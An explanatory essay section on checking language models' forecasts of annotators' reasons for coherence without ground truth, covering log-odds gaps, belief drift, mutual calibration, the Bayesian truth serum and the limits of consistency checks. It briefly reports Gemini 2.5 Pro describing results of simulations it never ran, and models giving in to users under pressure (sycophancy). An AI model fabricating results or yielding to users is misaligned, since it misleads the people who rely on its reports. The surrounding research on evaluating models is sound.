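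Asking a model related questions in separate chats is a harder test than asking them all in one chat. When Filbry and colleagues put related forecasting questions to three models in separate chats, the models broke most of the rules more than half the time. With all the questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 failed in one case out of 30.

The second equation failed in an earlier example, where a model forecast the label at 70% although its own probabilities for the reasons implied 82%. *Latent Coherence* measures such gaps in log-odds:

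gap = ln(0.70 / 0.30) − ln(0.82 / 0.18) ≈ −0.67.

Some of its test questions resemble inferring an annotator's reason. For example, a model judges from a news source's track record whether the source is careful or careless, and then how likely its latest claim is to be true. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Every model's probabilities for the hidden states added up to almost exactly 1, so checking the first equation would have caught very little.

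The gap can't be larger than the errors in the two forecasts combined. A gap of 0.67 therefore means that at least one forecast is wrong by 0.33 or more. We can tell this without knowing the right answer, but we can't tell which forecast is wrong. On questions with gaps above 0.5, the forecast built from the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Rewording the questions helps separate gaps that depend on wording from gaps that persist. Gemini and GLM 5.3 both had average gaps of 0.26, but Gemini's tended to persist, while GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them.

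### Confidence that drifts

To see the third equation fail, take the first pair in the running example, where the model starts with 50% on accuracy. Suppose it would go up to 65% if the annotator chose A, because A is more accurate, and to 52% if the annotator chose B, because they must have spotted an error in A. The average is

0.82 × 0.65 + 0.18 × 0.52 ≈ 0.63.

The model expects to gain 13 points of confidence in accuracy from a label it hasn't seen.

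He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a similar drift while models reason. They fitted the line

change in belief = β × starting belief + constant + error,

where β should be zero. A positive β means that the model moves further towards whatever it already favoured. It was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, averaging about 0.04 per step on forecasting questions and 0.10 on questions of value from a debating forum. At 0.10, two beliefs that start 20 points apart are about 24 points apart after two steps. On the forecasting questions, set-ups with larger scores also had worse Brier scores.

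He and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each belief from the model's text. Such ratings are noisy, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that this noise biases the test. If a rating is too high by chance, the next change will look like a fall, so independent noise lowers β and can hide some of the drift.

The third equation uses the model's own forecast of the label. If we use the real label frequencies instead, the equation also tests the model's priors. In the earlier example, 20% of annotators go by accuracy, 60% go by length and 20% click carelessly, but the model's priors are 50%, 30% and 20%. On discriminating pairs, the model's average probability for accuracy would fall from 50% to 34% after one label from each annotator, which shows that its prior for accuracy was too high. On familiar pairs, the average would stay at 50%, because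 these annotators choose A exactly as often as the model predicts.

A model may pass many checks and still hold contradictory beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that testing beliefs two at a time doesn't show that they are all consistent together. For example, a model might think that each of three annotators labels by either accuracy or length, and be certain that any two of them use different reasons. Its beliefs about any one pair are consistent, but three annotators can't all differ when there are only two possible reasons.

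### Borrowing calibration from another forecaster

Two forecasters can each be coherent and still contradict each other. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, call two forecasters *mutually calibrated* if some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. Checking this requires only their forecasts.

In their example, the forecasters predict whether investments will double in value. The *reference* always says 50% and is known to be calibrated. The *primary* forecaster says 10% for half the investments and 70% for the rest, which averages 40%. They can't both be calibrated, and a trader can profit from the contradiction by betting against doubling with the reference and on doubling with the primary, each time at the forecaster's own odds. (A tiny bonus persuades both to accept.)

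| Primary's forecast | Trader's gain if the investment doubles | Trader's gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| 70% | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 |

The trader makes 0.1 per investment on average, whatever the investments do. That is the gap between 50% and 40%.

Kong and colleagues use the contradiction to correct the primary. They first find every set of forecasts it could give that would be compatible with a calibrated reference. In the example, these are all the pairs of forecasts that average 50%. They then pick the compatible forecasts closest to the original ones, a step called *projection*, with distance defined by whichever proper score they want to improve. For the Brier score, 10% and 70% become 20% and 80%. Kong and colleagues prove that

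expected score before − expected score after ≥ distance moved,

where lower scores are better. The distance here is the average squared change, 0.01. A guaranteed improvement is possible only if the two forecasters are not mutually calibrated.

The guarantee applies only to the score, so the forecasts can still be badly wrong. If 90% of the first group of investments doubled and 10% of the second did, the new forecasts of 20% and 80% would still be nearly the reverse of the actual rates, even though their Brier score would be 0.01 better than before.

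The experiments used the chat version of a small language model as the primary and its *base* version as the reference. The base version had not yet been trained to follow instructions and was less accurate but better calibrated. The table gives calibration errors on one set of exam questions.

| Model | Reference | Primary before | Primary after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 |
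| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 |

On these questions and a second set, the error fell by 47% to 87%, and accuracy hardly changed. Kong and colleagues also tried a reference that shuffled the options and gave them all the same probability. It helped much less, so a reference has to be informative as well as calibrated.

A base model is a poor reference for reasons, because good calibration on exam questions is weak evidence that it can identify why annotators like long answers. Kong and colleagues suggest checking a reference on a small set of questions with known answers, but nobody has a comparable set of labels with known reasons.

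The most promising candidate is probably a share estimated by experiment. In the editing example, shortening response A showed that 30% of annotators go by length. A forecast of 30% for every annotator in that population is then calibrated, even though it doesn't distinguish between annotators. Suppose a model gives length a probability of 70% for half the annotators and 30% for the other half. Its average is 50%, so projection would lower the two figures to 50% and 10% and improve the Brier score by 0.04. If the experiment was misleading and the real share was 50%, the same correction would make the score 0.04 worse. The method also doesn't show whether the model gave the higher probability to the right half of the annotators.

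Even inaccurate judges can be useful when some answers are known. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows that a judge who is right 30% of the time is as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, because its votes can be reversed. On one benchmark, keeping all 174 judges instead of the best five roughly halved the calibration error. But Li used labelled examples to find out which judges to reverse. Without any known reasons, we can't tell whether a judge is usually right or usually wrong about annotators' reasons.

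### Rewarding stated reasons

*Peer prediction* scores each person's report by comparing it with other people's reports. It was designed for questions whose answers nobody can check, so it is an obvious method to try on stated reasons.

Suppose we ask many annotators whether they judged by accuracy or by length. Beforehand, they all believe that the share who judge by accuracy is equally likely to be 80% or 40%. An annotator who judged by length takes their own case as evidence, now thinks the 40% figure is 75% likely, and expects half of the others to have judged by length. An annotator who judged by accuracy expects only a third of the others to have judged by length.

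In the original form of peer prediction, the organiser knows these beliefs and treats each answer as a forecast. Saying "length" counts as forecasting a 50% chance that another annotator will say "length", and saying "accuracy" counts as forecasting a 33% chance. The organiser scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, where lower is better. If the others are honest, an annotator who judged by length expects a score of 0.25 for saying "length" and 0.28 for saying "accuracy", and so does better by answering honestly.

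Organisers seldom know what annotators believe. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, gets around this by asking each person for their answer and for a prediction of how everyone will answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give the score as

score = log(share who gave your answer / average predicted share) + Σ share × log(your predicted share / share).

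The average is a geometric mean, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The sum rewards accurate predictions. The other part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. With honest annotators, that part comes to the following, in bits:

| Annotators who judged by accuracy | Score for saying "accuracy" | Score for saying "length" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.35 | −0.85 |
| 40% | −0.49 | 0.50 |

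An annotator who judged by length thinks the bottom row is three times as likely as the top row. They expect 0.16 for telling the truth and −0.28 for saying "accuracy". An annotator who judged by accuracy expects 0.07 for telling the truth and −0.40 for lying.

Truthful reporting is an equilibrium here, meaning that nobody expects to gain by lying while the others are honest. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists four assumptions behind the general result:

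- Everyone starts with the same beliefs about how common each answer is.
- Those beliefs treat all respondents alike.
- Once the true shares are fixed, one person's answer carries no information about another's.
- The group is large, so that no single report moves the averages.

The serum also requires that people with different answers make different predictions, as the two kinds of annotator do in the example. It assumes a large group, which is a practical problem for preference data because a pair may have only a handful of labels, although later versions work with small groups.

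Annotators can score at least as well in a dishonest equilibrium as in an honest one, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024). For example, if every annotator swapped the words "accuracy" and "length" in both their answers and their predictions, all the scores would stay the same. This problem is similar to the sign flip that Armstrong and Mindermann found in rewards and planners, but it is milder, and ordinary honesty is usually enough to rule it out.

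### When everyone is wrong about themselves

The serum could help with annotators who know that length swayed them but are embarrassed to admit it. In the example, admitting it scores 0.44 bits more than hiding it. The serum wouldn't help with annotators who sincerely misunderstand their own choices, like the people who justified an answer they had rejected.

If half of the annotators who say "accuracy" in the example had actually judged by length, but believed what they said, every answer, prediction and score would stay the same. The serum rewards people for reporting what they believe about their reasons, and these annotators do. If everybody shared the mistake, they would all say "accuracy" and predict that everyone else would too. They would all score zero, and the reports would contain no sign of a problem.

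Replacing the annotators with samples from a language model leads to the same difficulty. Mytsyk and colleagues used the serum to train a model not to give in to users, without an answer key, by treating a group of its own responses to a question as the respondents. The share of answers it changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. This is useful for questions to which the model already tends to know the answer, but Mytsyk and colleagues say the method draws out the model's own belief, not the correct answer. A model that believes most annotators check facts would learn to say so more firmly, whether or not they do.

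### Consistent and wrong

A model can pass every check in this section and still be wrong about the reason. In the earlier example, most annotators judge by length, but the model assumes that only 30% do. Suppose the model also assumes that half of those who judge by length will say "accuracy" when asked, but three quarters actually do. Annotators who don't judge by length all say "accuracy", as before. The annotators label only familiar pairs, and we ask about those who chose A.

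| Check | Model's figure | Figure it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the reasons, added up | 55% + 33% + 12% | 100% |
| Forecast that an annotator chooses A | 82% | 82% implied by the reasons, and 82% of real annotators |
| Average probability of accuracy after the label | 50% | 50% before the label |
| Forecast that the annotator says "accuracy" | 84% | 84% of real annotators |
| Probability that accuracy was the reason | 55% | 22% of real annotators |

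Only the last row is wrong, and nobody can check it without knowing the actual reasons. The model underestimates both how many people label by length and how many of those people misreport it, and the two errors cancel out in its predictions of the stated reasons. Comparing it with another model wouldn't help if that model made the same assumptions, since the two would be mutually calibrated. Labels on discriminating pairs would reveal this model's error, but not that of a model that reversed both an annotator's goals and their planning.

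Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved something similar about a method for finding what a language model knows. The method searches the model's internal activity for a signal that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, with one of them close to 1. Any yes-or-no feature of the question can meet these conditions perfectly, although the hope was that few things besides knowledge would. The signal only has to give the statement 100% and its negation 0% when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent.

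Farquhar and colleagues also showed this problem in practice. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews, several methods of this kind often separated the prompts by which word was added, and their accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%. When the prompt mentioned a character's opinion of the review, the methods found that opinion. A search for a consistent signal that the annotator valued accuracy could just as easily find response length, which is a very prominent feature.

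Coherence is also becoming easier to produce. Filbry and colleagues gave models invented protein classes, exact rules for how each class behaves in experiments, and a series of results. The models updated their probabilities badly without reasoning, but newer ones came close to the exact posterior when they reasoned. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run, but it matched the correct method once it could run code. The researchers supplied the priors and likelihoods in these tests. A model that reasons about annotators has to come up with its own, which can be wrong even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

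Passing these checks will mean even less if developers train models to pass them. *Latent Coherence* describes a proposal by LawZero, an AI safety organisation, for a predictor whose training penalises inconsistent probabilities among hidden explanations. That is a sensible way to remove contradictions, but these checks would then be open to the criticism Chen and colleagues make of semantic entropy, that it measures only whether outputs agree.

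Failures are much more informative, because a contradiction proves that at least one number is wrong, whatever the annotator was thinking. In *Latent Coherence*, errors were two to five times as large for forecasts with gaps above 0.5 as for those with gaps of at most 0.1. Developers can run these checks on every pair in a dataset without asking any annotators, and discard or redo the estimates that fail. They should still use some discriminating pairs to test estimates that passed, since a model like the one in the table would never fail these checks.
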